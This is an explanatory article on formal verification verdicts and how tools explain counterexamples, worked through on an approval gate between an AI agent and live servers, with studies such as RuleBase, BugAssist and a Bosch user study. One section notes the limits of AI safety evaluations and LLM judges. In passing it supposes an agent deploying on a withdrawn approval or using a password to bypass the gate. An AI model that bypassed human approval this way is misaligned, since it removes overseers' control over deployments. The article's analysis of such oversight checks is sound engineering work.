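# Explaining verification verdicts so that engineers can trust and act on them

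## What a verdict says and what it leaves out

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish whether a computer system behaves as its designers require. Chip makers apply it to hardware designs, and software teams apply it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. An engineer gives a tool a description of the system and a written statement of its requirements. The tool returns one of three verdicts: the system violates the requirements, the system meets them, or the tool could not decide. An engineer who has to ship or repair something based on that verdict needs to know what the tool checked and what it assumed.

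The written statement is the specification, and a single requirement in it is a property. The description of the system is a model. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes the classic arrangement, in which the model is a graph whose nodes are the states a system can be in and whose edges are the steps it can take. A program called a model checker tests whether the graph satisfies the specification. If it does not, the checker produces a counterexample, which is a path through the graph that breaks a property. Other tools translate program code and its specification into logical constraints and pass these to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether the constraints can all be true together.

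The engineer also has to state what the system's surroundings may do, and these environment assumptions narrow the search. YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog* explains that in SBY, an open-source hardware checker, an "assume" statement restricts the possibilities the tool examines, while the solver tries to make an "assert" statement false.

Many properties concern time, and engineers write them in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977. Two of its operators are enough for most purposes. G p ("globally") means that p is true at every step of a run, and F p ("finally") means that p is true at some step, now or later. So G(request → F grant) means that a grant eventually follows every request. A finite record that ends at a step where p is false is enough to disprove G p, but no finite record can disprove F p, because p might still become true later.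 A counterexample to F p therefore has to be an endless run, which tools usually present as a few steps followed by a loop.

### The approval gate

Consider a gate between an AI agent and a company's live servers. The agent writes code and asks to deploy it, a person approves or does not, and the gate should let the code through only with approval. Three signals, each 0 or 1, describe every step. The signal req is 1 when the agent asks to deploy, ok is 1 when approval is in force, and run is 1 when the gate lets the code through. The property is

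G(run → ok)

or, in words: at every step, if the code runs, approval is in force at that same step.

Suppose the designer worries that an approval may arrive a step ahead of the request, and has the gate remember it. The gate then computes run = req and (ok now or ok one step earlier). This version honours an approval that the person has since withdrawn. A model checker returns "fails", with this trace, the step-by-step record of the signals in one run:

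| Step | req | ok | run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At step 2 the agent asks to run code but has no approval, so nothing runs. The person approves at step 3, and the code runs. By step 4 the person has withdrawn approval, but the gate still uses the approval from step 3. This breaks the property because run stays at 1 while ok is 0. SBY's traces also normally end on the cycle where the assertion fails, according to YosysHQ's *FAQs relating to SBY*. For an assertion tied to a clock edge, however, the fault lies one step before the end, and the manual says new users often find this confusing.

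The trace could be shorter, because approval without a request (010) followed by a request without approval (101) already breaks the property in two steps. A checker that searches breadth-first, trying every one-step run before any two-step run, returns a shortest counterexample. Breadth-first search is common practice. For example, *Specula* (2026) reports on an autonomous tool that found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 200 of them through model checking. Of those 200, breadth-first search found 187 and random simulation found 13. The traces from random simulation are not the shortest.

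The faulty gate's behaviour at any step depends on three bits (req, ok and the remembered ok), and exactly one of their eight combinations breaks the property. The repaired gate computes run = req and ok. It has no memory, so the four combinations of req and ok cover everything it can do. Its verdict, "holds", therefore applies to every possible run of the model, of any length.

An assumption can reverse a verdict. If the engineer tells the tool to assume that nobody ever withdraws an approval, the faulty gate passes too. The tool's logic is still sound, but the result is useless because the assumption excludes the case that mattered.

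The third verdict, inconclusive, also needs careful reading. YosysHQ's *Getting Started* shows one for a small data queue. SBY found no violation in the first 20 steps from the starting state. It then failed to prove by induction that a stretch of good steps always leads to another good one, so it printed UNKNOWN. It also saved a trace from the failed induction, which may begin in a state the real system never reaches and so is not yet evidence of a bug.

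*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes how the Competition on Software Verification, a regular contest between tools, scores answers. A tool earns 2 points for a correct pass and 1 for a correct report of a violation. It loses 32 for passing a faulty program and 16 for a false alarm, so one wrong pass cancels sixteen correct ones. An undecided case scores zero. The organisers also want each answer to come with a file of evidence that a second tool can confirm. Every category of task has a format for evidence of a violation. Several categories, including programs with arrays or floating-point numbers, have no format for evidence of a pass, so a pass there counts without evidence.

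### Whether the property is the right one

The repaired gate satisfies G(run → ok). So does a gate that never lets anything through, since run is then always 0. That would be a vacuous pass, meaning that part of the property was never tested. A gate that computes run = ok also satisfies the property, but it deploys code that nobody asked to deploy. The engineer would have to add a property such as G((req and ok) → F run) to rule out the blocked gate, and G(run → req) to rule out the gate that deploys without a request.

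Such slack is common. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 routines that had passed verification in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to the code. It classed a specification as weak if two programs can both satisfy it yet return different results for the same valid input. The specifications of 3,323 routines (85%) were weak. One routine computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its specification, which the source benchmark had labelled strong, requires only that the answer not be negative. Given a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the routine returns 462, but a version that returns 0 for every ladder also passes verification.

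A weak specification is not necessarily wrong, because a good specification often leaves the programmer some freedom. Benchmark exercises may also be sloppier than production code. But *IronSpec* (2024) reports ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, with at least one in each.

A specification can also be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software written by AI coding agents, describes a routine in FrodoKEM, a cryptographic scheme with several parameter sets. The routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct for the smallest set but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof that the code was free of run-time errors succeeded, and only tests with known answers on the larger sets revealed the defect.

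### Whether the model matches reality

In the model, ok is either 0 or 1. The proof doesn't cover the possibility that ok is a database entry in the company's systems that takes a minute to update, or that the agent holds a password that lets it bypass the gate.

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, list such gaps in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. It also assumes that devices with direct access to memory are absent or well behaved. The developers advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about these assumptions first, because they are much more likely to cause trouble than the program that checked the proof.

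In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested that kind of advice on three other systems. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar keep data consistent across several machines, and all three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by running the servers under duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and spurious system errors.

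| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code linking the proved part to network and disk) | 11 | In Verdi, a client could smuggle extra commands into one request |
| Verification tools | 3 | In IronFleet, a build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | In IronFleet, nothing required a repeated request to take effect only once |
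| The proved protocols | 0 | |

IronFleet's code filtered out repeated requests, although its specification did not require it to. The researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the consistency guarantee differently. An application programmer who relied on the usual meaning of the guarantee would have had no warning from the verdict.

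The build tool's fault was cruder. It stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, which gave the error count, so it missed the second, which reported that the prover had crashed. While the prover kept crashing, every program passed, including one that asserted "false". *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) argues that a verified checker counts as unverified if it prints the wrong verdict.

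The table's zero for protocol bugs is as informative as the sixteen bugs found elsewhere. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, the most intricate part of such systems. One year of bug reports for four comparable systems without proofs contained 12 protocol bugs. The comparison is loose because the verified systems were research prototypes and the others were large products with many users. Still, the proofs seem to have kept bugs out of the code they covered.

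Later work has mostly found the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an AI agent running 105 million malformed or random inputs through a compression library with a core that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a proof assistant. The tests found no memory faults in the verified code, but Lean's runtime had one, and an unverified part of the library crashed on a crafted file. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in the verified specifications and proofs.

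Proof assistants also have components that are assumed to be correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Lean accepted a bogus proof of that theorem. Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function gave a different result from the function's compiled code, and that contradiction could be used to prove anything. Lean's core proof checker was not at fault. Listing the axioms behind the "proof" showed that it relied on the compiler, so readers who checked the list could see a warning sign.

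### How AI safety checks differ

AI developers also rely on verdicts. Evaluations test a model on prepared tasks and report a score or rate. Guardrails can block or correct an output or action before it takes effect, and monitors watch a system in use and flag behaviour for review. Here, "AI safety checks" refers to all of these.

An evaluation covers only a sample of possible inputs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) distinguishes testing, which can show that bugs are absent on the inputs tried, from verification, which can show that they are absent on all inputs within scope. Suppose the company drops the gate, instructs the agent in plain English never to deploy without approval, and tests it in 300 independent staged sessions. If the agent acts on a withdrawn approval in one session in a thousand, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 sessions is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The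 model checker was certain to find the faulty gate's one bad combination because it had only eight to try, but nobody can list every conversation an agent might have.

The requirement has changed as well. "Never deploy without approval" doesn't specify whether approval given on Monday covers a version with one line corrected on Tuesday, or whether "looks fine to me" in a chat counts as approval. A judge has to decide these questions for each transcript, and in a large evaluation the judge is often another language model.

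How well these judges do depends heavily on the judge and the task. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three fairly small open models rated about 280,000 responses and agreed unanimously on only about 22% of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit material such as violence. By contrast, *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two judge models with three people on 80 samples and found that, for final responses, the judges' severity scores correlated with the people's at 0.82, slightly above the 0.78 among the people. People also read the requirement differently, so some of the disagreement comes from the requirement itself.

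Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, three judge models missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, one of them by about fourteen to one in one set-up. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a judge built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. A human audit found 112 false alarms and two misses among 855 responses from agents with memory. A developer who reads "2% unsafe" in an evaluation report cannot know whether the true figure is higher or lower until someone has audited that judge on that task.

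## Finding the cause of a failure in a counterexample

An engineer with a counterexample must work out which of its values matter. The faulty gate's trace has only twelve values, but real traces are far longer. Groce notes in *Error Explanation and Fault Localization with Distance Metrics* (2005) that a trace can include hundreds or thousands of lines of code unrelated to the error. The engineer also doesn't know at the start whether the mistake is in the program, the specification or the environment assumptions.

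Groce distinguishes explaining an error from locating a fault. Explaining an error means helping a person understand from the trace what went wrong, and the real test is whether programmers can then correct it. Locating a fault means identifying the parts of the system that need to change, which researchers can score against a known answer.

An engineer can cut down a trace by marking the values the failure depends on, finding a passing run that differs as little as possible from the failing one, or searching the program for statements that could be wrong. Each method gives a different answer for the gate.

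### Causes inside the trace

*Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) describes a feature of RuleBase PE, IBM's hardware verification platform. The feature is meant for a verification engineer who checks a circuit that somebody else designed. She leaves the debugging to the designer, but she needs to know at which step the property failed and which of its conditions broke. If the property is "ERROR never occurs", she can scan the trace for a step where ERROR is 1, but scanning becomes slow when a property combines several conditions across several steps. RuleBase therefore puts a red dot on each value in the trace that caused the failure.

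This requires a definition of "cause". The simplest is counterfactual: a value caused the failure if the property would not have failed had that value been different. This works on the gate's four-step trace. G(run → ok) fails at step 4, where run is 1 and ok is 0. If run changes to 0, the failure disappears, and the same happens if ok changes to 1. Changing any one of the other ten values leaves step 4 as it was. So two of the twelve values are causes. (Each value here changes on its own, and the gate's rule for computing run plays no part.)

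The simple definition breaks down when a trace contains more than one violation. Suppose the person approves again at step 5 and withdraws again at step 6:

| Step | req | ok | run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The property now fails at steps 4 and 6. No single change repairs both, so by the counterfactual test nothing caused the failure.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this problem with contingencies, which are changes to other values that expose a hidden dependence. As Chockler sets out their definition, X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

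- **AC1:** X = x and φ are both true in what actually happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, with new values w, such that (a) setting X ← x′ and W ← w makes φ false, and (b) with X back at x, φ stays true, whether all or only some of the changes to W apply, and even if other variables return to their original values.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it would do.

Here φ is "the property fails on this trace". Let X be `run` at step 4, and let W contain only `run` at step 6, with the new value 0. With only the value in W changed, the trace still fails because of step 4, as (b) requires. If `run` at step 4 also changes to 0, the trace passes, as (a) requires, so `run` at step 4 is a cause. The same argument works for `ok` at step 4 and for `run` and `ok` at step 6, so four of the eighteen values are causes.

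Without part (b), someone could repair steps 4 and 6, break step 3 by setting ok to 0 there, and then call run = 1 at step 3 a cause because changing it would now remove the failure. Part (b) rules this out because the repairs to steps 4 and 6 already remove the failure by themselves. Beer and colleagues use a simpler rule for traces, in which a contingency may only change values that count against the property. For the gate, those values are run = 1 and ok = 0.

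Chockler and Halpern measure how much a cause matters by its degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other values that have to change before the cause becomes decisive. In the four-step trace k is 0, so run and ok at step 4 each have responsibility 1. In the six-step trace k is 1, so each of the four causes has responsibility 1/2. In Chockler's election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each has responsibility 1/6. When a cause's responsibility is below 1, an engineer can expect that correcting it alone won't make the trace pass.

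RuleBase would mark only two of the four causes in the gate's six-step trace, run and ok at step 4, and would leave step 6 blank. Beer and colleagues define causes only for the first failure, the earliest point at which the property is false. They found that users care most about this failure and that focusing on it leaves fewer dots to read. In one of their examples, a condition fails at cycles 12 and 15, but only cycle 12 gets dots. Blank steps after the first failure are therefore not evidence that the rest of the trace is free of failures.

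#### Why RuleBase approximates

Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for every case. Testing one contingency, a proposed set of changes, is quick because it only requires evaluating the property on the altered trace. The difficulty is the number of contingencies. With thirty values that could change, each candidate cause has 2²⁹ of them, more than 500 million.

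RuleBase therefore uses an approximation that makes one pass over the trace. It first rewrites the property so that "not" applies only to single signals, which turns run → ok into (not run) or ok. It then works through the formula as follows:

- For a single signal, it marks the value if it is the wrong one.
- For "and", it collects the marks from every side that fails.
- For "or", it collects marks only if both sides fail.
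- For G, it moves forward to the first step where the inner part fails and collects the marks there.

At steps 1 to 3 of the gate's trace, at least one side of the "or" is true, so the algorithm moves on. At step 4 both sides are false, and the algorithm marks `run` and `ok`.

The algorithm finds every cause, but it can also mark values that are not causes. Beer and colleagues give the example a U (b U c), where p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true. In their trace, a is true at the first step and everything else is false. The algorithm marks b at the first step, although b is not a cause there, because any other change that would make the value of b matter already makes the formula true. On three formulas based on real specifications, the algorithm found exactly the set of causes. Chockler reports that it does so on all but contrived examples.

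Analysis time depends on the property. Traces of up to 5,000 cycles took less than two seconds for a condition without nested temporal operators, but a 1,000-cycle trace took 70 seconds for a property with a nested U, which is a long wait in an interactive viewer. Beer and colleagues also say that users rely on the dots and understand counterexamples much faster with them, but the researchers report no controlled comparison.

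#### Causes that the property does not mention

RuleBase's method needs only the trace and the property, so it works with a trace from any tool. For the same reason, it can't mark a signal that the property leaves out. Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues show that this limit can hide the cause of a violation in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, which covers requirements that compare several runs, such as "two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs". In their example system, a secret input determines the public output. The viewer HyperVis, which works from the traces and the formula alone, highlights the outputs that differ but not the secret input.

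Coenen and colleagues also use the system model to compute causes, and their tool finds the secret input. They use Halpern's later version of the definition, in which a contingency can only hold a value at what it was in the actual run. On six small examples, the tool found all minimal causes in 0.06 to 1.5 seconds, but in the worst case the search grows exponentially with the size of the system.

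In the gate example, taking the model into account adds a cause. If the person had not approved at step 3, the gate would have had no approval stored, and run would have been 0 at step 4. So ok = 1 at step 3 is also a cause, alongside req = 1 and ok = 0 at step 4. That approval is the best clue in the trace to the faulty memory, but RuleBase would not mark it with a dot.

### The nearest passing run

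An engineer can also ask what would need to have been different for the run to succeed. The philosopher David Lewis held that an effect depends on a cause if, in the possible worlds most like ours where the cause is missing, the effect is missing too. Philosophers have argued over how to measure how similar two worlds are, but program runs are easier to compare. Groce built a tool called explain on this idea and described it in *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (2004).

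The tool extends CBMC, a model checker for C programs. CBMC unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and gives every assignment its own variable, so that each run becomes a list of values of the same length. The distance between two runs is then

d(a, b) = the number of variables that have different values in a and b.

Given a failing run a, the tool explain uses a constraint solver to find the passing run b with the smallest distance d(a, b). It then presents the differences between the two runs as the explanation.

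Groce demonstrates this on a short program that should store the smallest of three inputs in "least" and the largest in "most", and then checks that least ≤ most. One line puts the second input into "most" when it should go into "least". The nearest passing run differs from the counterexample in four of seventeen values, starting with the third input, which drops from about 2.1 billion to 0. Δ-slicing then lets a changed value revert to its failing value if the check still passes. This removes one difference, which comes from a line that neither run executes.

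The remaining differences are accurate but not very helpful. The faulty line still executes in the passing run, and "most" still holds the wrong number. The run passes only because "least" is now 0 and the check is just least ≤ most. When a specification is weak, the nearest run that satisfies it may also be wrong.

#### Results on real code

In *Error explanation with distance metrics* (2005), Groce, Chaki and colleagues evaluated the tool on part of TCAS, which warns airliners of possible collisions. Researchers had made 41 faulty versions of this 173-line program, and Groce and colleagues concentrated on five whose faults violated the available specification. The score, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the program that an ideal reader could skip if she started at the reported lines and worked outwards along the program's dependencies until she reached the fault.

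| Report given to the reader | Average score |
|---|---|
| The counterexample alone | 0.42 |
| explain | 0.61 |
| explain with slicing | 0.18 |
| explain with added assumptions | 0.88 |
| explain with added assumptions and slicing | 0.91 |

The runs took about five seconds on average. The last two rows cover the four versions for which the researchers had to add assumptions. For comparison, an error explainer in NASA's Java PathFinder had an average score of 0.59, and a method that chooses the most similar passing test from an existing collection averaged 0.31 or 0.48, depending on the variant.

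The usefulness of the explanation depended on the assumptions given to the tool. One faulty version had a ">" where the correct program has "≥", and the property had the form "if this condition holds, the system must not give that advice". The nearest passing run changed an input so that the condition no longer held. The property then passed trivially, and the explanation had nothing to do with the fault. After the researchers told the tool to assume that the condition held, the first computed value that differed between the failing and passing runs was on the faulty line.

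Groce and colleagues say a tool could add this kind of assumption automatically, because it can detect the "if" in the property. Another version also needed the assumption that the collision-avoidance system was switched on, and adding it requires a person who knows how TCAS works.

Slicing lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.18 for a related reason. In four versions, the unsliced report contained the faulty line only by accident, because a changed input affected many later values. Slicing removed those side effects and left nothing useful. An explanation that nearly vanishes after slicing therefore suggests that the tool compared the failure with the wrong passing run.

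The researchers also tried the tool on 2,987 lines of µC/OS-II, a small operating-system kernel. A missing "return" allowed the kernel to release a lock twice. CBMC found a 43-step counterexample in 44 seconds, and explain took another 62 seconds to narrow the problem to a block of four lines. The explanation scored 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the raw counterexample. Under an alternative scoring method, the explanation scored 0.81 and the counterexample 0.00. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the scoring method, and neither score measures whether a programmer fixes the bug sooner.

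#### The gate, and the difference between a cause and a defect

Any passing run of the faulty gate has to obey the gate's own rule, run = req and (ok now or ok one step earlier). Three passing runs lie close to the four-step counterexample:

| What happens differently | Values that change | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person does not withdraw approval | ok at step 4 | 1 |
| The agent does not ask at step 4 | req and run at step 4 | 2 |
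| The person does not approve at step 3 | ok at step 3, run at steps 3 and 4 | 3 |

The nearest one changes only ok at step 4, where the reviewer withdrew her approval. The defect is in the gate's formula, because she was entitled to withdraw her approval and the gate exists to respect that decision. But ok = 0 at step 4 is a cause by every definition so far, and nothing would have gone wrong if she had left her approval in place, so a naive reader of this explanation would blame her.

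A cause is a value in one trace on which the failure depends, whereas a defect is a part of the design that somebody should change. To find the defect from the cause, an engineer has to know which parts of the system behaved correctly, and the trace doesn't contain that information.

She can supply it through assumptions, as in the TCAS study. If she assumes that approval is absent at step 4, the nearest passing run becomes the one in which the agent doesn't ask. If she also assumes that the agent does ask, only the third row of the table remains. That row shows that an approval at step 3 affects what the gate does at step 4, so she knows to examine the memory.

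### From the trace to the faulty code

A programmer who has to repair the system needs lines of code, and two techniques search for them directly.

#### Comparing failing and passing traces

In *From Symptom to Cause*, Ball, Naik and Rajamani (2003) compared a failing trace with the many passing traces that a model checker had already explored while searching for a failure. Their algorithm removes from the failing trace every step that also occurs in some passing trace, and reports the steps that are left. It then blocks those steps and runs the checker again, so the programmer gets one trace for each cause instead of dozens for the same mistake.

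Their introductory example is a program that should alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. After acquiring the lock, the program reaches a branch where only one side releases it. Every passing trace takes that side, so the algorithm marks the other side, which is where the missing statement belongs.

Ball and colleagues tested the method in SLAM, Microsoft's checker for C programs, on 30 Windows device drivers, checking two properties. SLAM reported 15 failing traces in eight drivers, each 44 to 248 steps long. The algorithm reduced 11 of these traces to between one and seven steps, and the researchers confirmed by hand that those steps were the real causes.

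In three of the four misses, the faulty code also ran in passing traces. For example, a program may ignore the result of a function and always record "success". When the function succeeds, the same lines produce the right answer, so the comparison removes them. The researchers could catch such faults by also comparing variable values, but the algorithm then marked everything from the fault to the end of the trace. The fourth miss occurred because SLAM checks a simplified version of the program, which contained a passing trace that the real program can't produce.

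The gate is an example of the first kind of miss. It has no branches and uses the same formula at every step, so passing and failing traces cover the same lines, and comparing those lines finds no difference. Comparing values as well would identify step 4, because the code runs there on a remembered approval alone, which never happens in a passing run.

#### Finding statements that could be changed

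Jose and Majumdar (2010), in *Cause Clue Clauses*, avoid passing runs altogether. Their tool, BugAssist, looks for the smallest set of program statements whose replacement could remove the failure. It works in three steps:

1. It translates the statements along the failing path into logical constraints.
2. It adds the failing input and the requirement that the result be correct. Since this input leads to a wrong result, the constraints now contradict each other.
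3. It gives the constraints to a maximum-satisfiability solver, which keeps as many of them as possible without contradiction. The statements that the solver has to drop are the suspects.

The input and the requirement are "hard" constraints, which the solver may not drop. Otherwise it could remove the contradiction by changing the test or abandoning the requirement. The program's statements are "soft" constraints, which it may drop. Each time the solver returns a set of suspect statements, BugAssist excludes that set and runs the solver again, until no other set would remove the contradiction.

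Suppose the gate's code has three lines, which run in order at every step:

1. recent = ok or previous_ok
2. run = req and recent
3. previous_ok = ok

The hard constraints are the values of req and ok at the four steps, plus the requirement run → ok. At step 4, previous_ok is 1, so recent and run are both 1, but the requirement is met only if run is 0. Dropping any one of the three lines removes the contradiction, so BugAssist would report each line as a separate suspect. A programmer could make the repair at any of them, for instance by changing line 1 to recent = ok. The reviewer can't be a suspect because her withdrawal is part of the fixed input. With only three lines of code, this doesn't reduce the amount an engineer has to read, but it directs attention to the gate, which the nearest passing run did not do.

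A suspect is only a line whose replacement could satisfy the requirement. Replacing line 2 with run = 0 would also satisfy it, by blocking every deployment. Jose and Majumdar found a similar suspect in the final return statement of TCAS, where a programmer could hide the fault by returning the expected answer.

In an evaluation on 39 faulty versions of TCAS, BugAssist ran once for every failing test and used the original program's output as the requirement. It included the true fault among its suspects in 1,367 of 1,440 runs (95%). All 73 misses came from six versions. In some of these, the fault was a wrong value stored in an array, and BugAssist pointed to the lines that read the value rather than the line that stored it. On average, a programmer had to examine about 8% of the code, or roughly 14 lines.

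These figures come from a very small program with faults that researchers had planted, mostly one per version. The tool also had the correct output for every failing test, which a developer often lacks. It found the exact location of the fault in five of six larger cases, from programs of 374 to 726 lines, but only after other techniques had shortened the traces. One case took 0.19 seconds, while another, a long run of a 564-line scheduler, took almost 11 hours, about half an hour for each suspect.

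BugAssist also can't find missing code, because a missing statement has no constraint for the solver to drop. Comparing traces can find the omission if it is in a branch of its own, as in the lock example. The explain tool got within four lines of the missing "return" in µC/OS-II for the same reason.

*Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) presents CFaults, which combines all failing tests into a single maximum-satisfiability problem, so the faults it suggests must be consistent with every failure. CFaults was faster than BugAssist, HSD and a third tool on two collections of C programs, but generally slower than HSD on a set of circuits.

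### Choosing a technique

The choice depends mainly on what the engineer already has reason to trust. If she didn't write the design and doesn't yet know what went wrong, red dots are the natural place to start. They usually take seconds and don't require her to assume who or what is at fault. If the signals they mark don't explain the failure, a causal analysis that includes the model can bring in signals that don't appear in the property.

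The nearest passing run suits an engineer who suspects the environment more than the code. If the company's approval system made withdrawal impossible, she would have recognized the missing environment assumption at once from the explanation "ok should have stayed at 1". When the inputs are legitimate, she should expect to add assumptions and run the tool again, perhaps more than once.

If the input and the requirement are both right, the programmer can examine the code directly. BugAssist and its successors work best on a wrong expression in a short function. Trace comparison works better on longer code with many branches, where a forgotten call is a common mistake.

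None of these techniques can detect that the property itself is wrong. The gate's designer gave it a memory on purpose. If the company had wanted an approval to remain valid for one more step, the gate would be correct and G(run → ok) would be the mistake, but RuleBase would still mark the same two values and BugAssist would still list the same three lines. Someone who knows what the company intended has to look at the trace and decide whether the gate or the property is wrong, and she can do that only if she understands the trace.

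## Explaining a failure in the engineer's own terms

A trace lists signals and steps, but the people who decide whether the design or the requirement is wrong usually think in components and requirements. Red dots help an engineer find the values that matter, but she still has to work out which written requirement they concern and which component needs to change.

In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues describe a method that automates much of this work. They developed it at Bosch, a car parts supplier, and tested it with engineers there.

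### From a violated formula to a sentence

The method applies to contract-based designs, in which every component has a contract made up of assumptions about its surroundings and guarantees about its own behaviour. When engineers divide a component into smaller ones, the smaller components' contracts must together ensure the contract of the whole. A model checker can test this. If the test fails, every part could meet its own contract while the whole violates its contract.

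The method has six steps, of which the first and last are manual:

1. An engineer imports the component diagrams and requirements into FASTEN, an open-source modelling platform, and rewrites the informal requirements as contracts.
2. FASTEN translates the contracts into a formal model and a temporal-logic formula.
3. A model checker, NuSMV or nuXmv, tests the formula. If the formula is false, the checker returns it with a counterexample.
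4. The tool finds the inconsistent requirements inside the violated formula, and the part of each requirement that causes the conflict. It looks up which contracts and components these requirements belong to. It then marks the states in the counterexample where the error appears, and the variables involved.
5. The tool generates a statement in structured English and attaches the highlighted counterexample.
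6. The engineer changes the component model or the requirements, and runs the check again.

One of the examples is an electronic power steering system with redundant primary and secondary channels. The system as a whole guarantees that the primary channel is always "master" and the secondary always "slave". The primary channel's own guarantee is weaker, because it keeps the channel in master mode for the next step only when certain torque signals have the right values. The explanation lists both guarantees with their components and marks them as inconsistent. It also shows that the primary channel's mode is Passive in state 1.3 of the trace, where it should be Master.

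The approval gate could have an explanation of this kind too. Suppose the company's design divides a deployment service into an approval store, which keeps reporting an approval for one step after the person withdraws it, and a switch that runs the code whenever the agent asks and the store reports an approval. The explanation might read:

> The deployment service's guarantee "whenever code runs, approval is in force" is inconsistent with the approval store's guarantee "an approval counts for one more step". At step 4, run is 1 but should be 0.

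The first sentence points the engineer directly to the component with the memory, which red dots on `run` and `ok` would not do. The second sentence attributes the failure to `run` rather than `ok`. The formula doesn't determine that choice, so the tool also needs the information that the service controls `run` and the reviewer controls `ok`.

The word "expected" also implies that the requirement on the whole service is right, but the requirement itself may be wrong. One verification expert at Bosch said the key question was "whether the model or the specification is wrong".

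### What the Bosch engineers found difficult

That remark comes from a survey of 41 Bosch engineers that Kaleeswaran and colleagues carried out before testing the explanations. About half were safety or systems engineers, and about half had less than two years' experience with formal methods. Thirty found it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent requirements, and the same number found it at least slightly hard to understand the inconsistency.

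The engineers described four main obstacles: incomplete models, formal notation, complicated tools, and results that automotive specialists without expertise in logic could not understand. A safety engineer said of temporal-logic formulas that "often you just think you understood correctly what they mean". Experience helped only somewhat. Seven of the 11 engineers who rated themselves experts still found inconsistencies hard to understand.

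Generated explanations mainly address the last obstacle and reduce the notation an engineer has to read. They don't help with incomplete models, and somebody still has to write the contracts in step 1. One engineer doubted that easier notation would lead more people to use formal methods, saying that writing the formal model is the hard part and "if you can manage that, you can also manage the notation".

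### Testing the explanations

Thirteen engineers from the survey who knew some formal methods then took part in an experiment. Each first studied the model checker's raw output for a simple airbag system. They then watched a video about the explanation method and, within fifteen days of the first test, studied an explanation for the power steering system. Both times they had to identify the inconsistent components and requirements, give the reason for the inconsistency and propose a fix.

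| Engineers (out of 13) who | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
|---|---|---|
| found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| identified both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| identified every inconsistent requirement | 4 | 9 |
| gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| said the output gave them confidence | 6 | 13 |

The rise in correct fixes from 4 to 9 is better evidence than the results for identifying the inconsistent requirements. The explanation doesn't propose a fix, but it does quote those requirements, so to identify them engineers mostly had to find them on the page. Even so, four engineers picked out only some of them.

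The confidence figures from the two tests are hard to compare because the question changed. After the airbag test, the engineers said whether the model checker's results made them confident that they understood the inconsistencies. After the steering test, they said whether an approach like this one made them *more* confident, which is easier to agree with. All 13 agreed, but only 9 had a correct fix, so at least four engineers felt more confident without being able to repair the design, which may be a sign of overreliance.

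The experiment had no control group because the researchers thought it unrealistic to find the 30 or 40 participants they would have wanted for a true experiment. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021), which they published in advance, explains that engineers' working time costs money and that few people in one company know model checking.

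The study had no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first and the explanation second, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The participants also knew that the researchers had built the method, which may have made their opinions more favorable. The researchers tried to limit this by keeping the answers anonymous.

Two other features of the design biased the comparison against the explanation. The explanation came with the steering system, which was harder. Seven engineers called that system difficult, while eleven said the airbag system was not. The researchers had also highlighted the inconsistent requirements in the raw output, which a model checker doesn't do. Nobody can tell from these data whether the biases cancel out. The researchers could have separated some of them with the same 13 people by giving half the group the explanation for the airbag system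 and the other half the one for the steering system.

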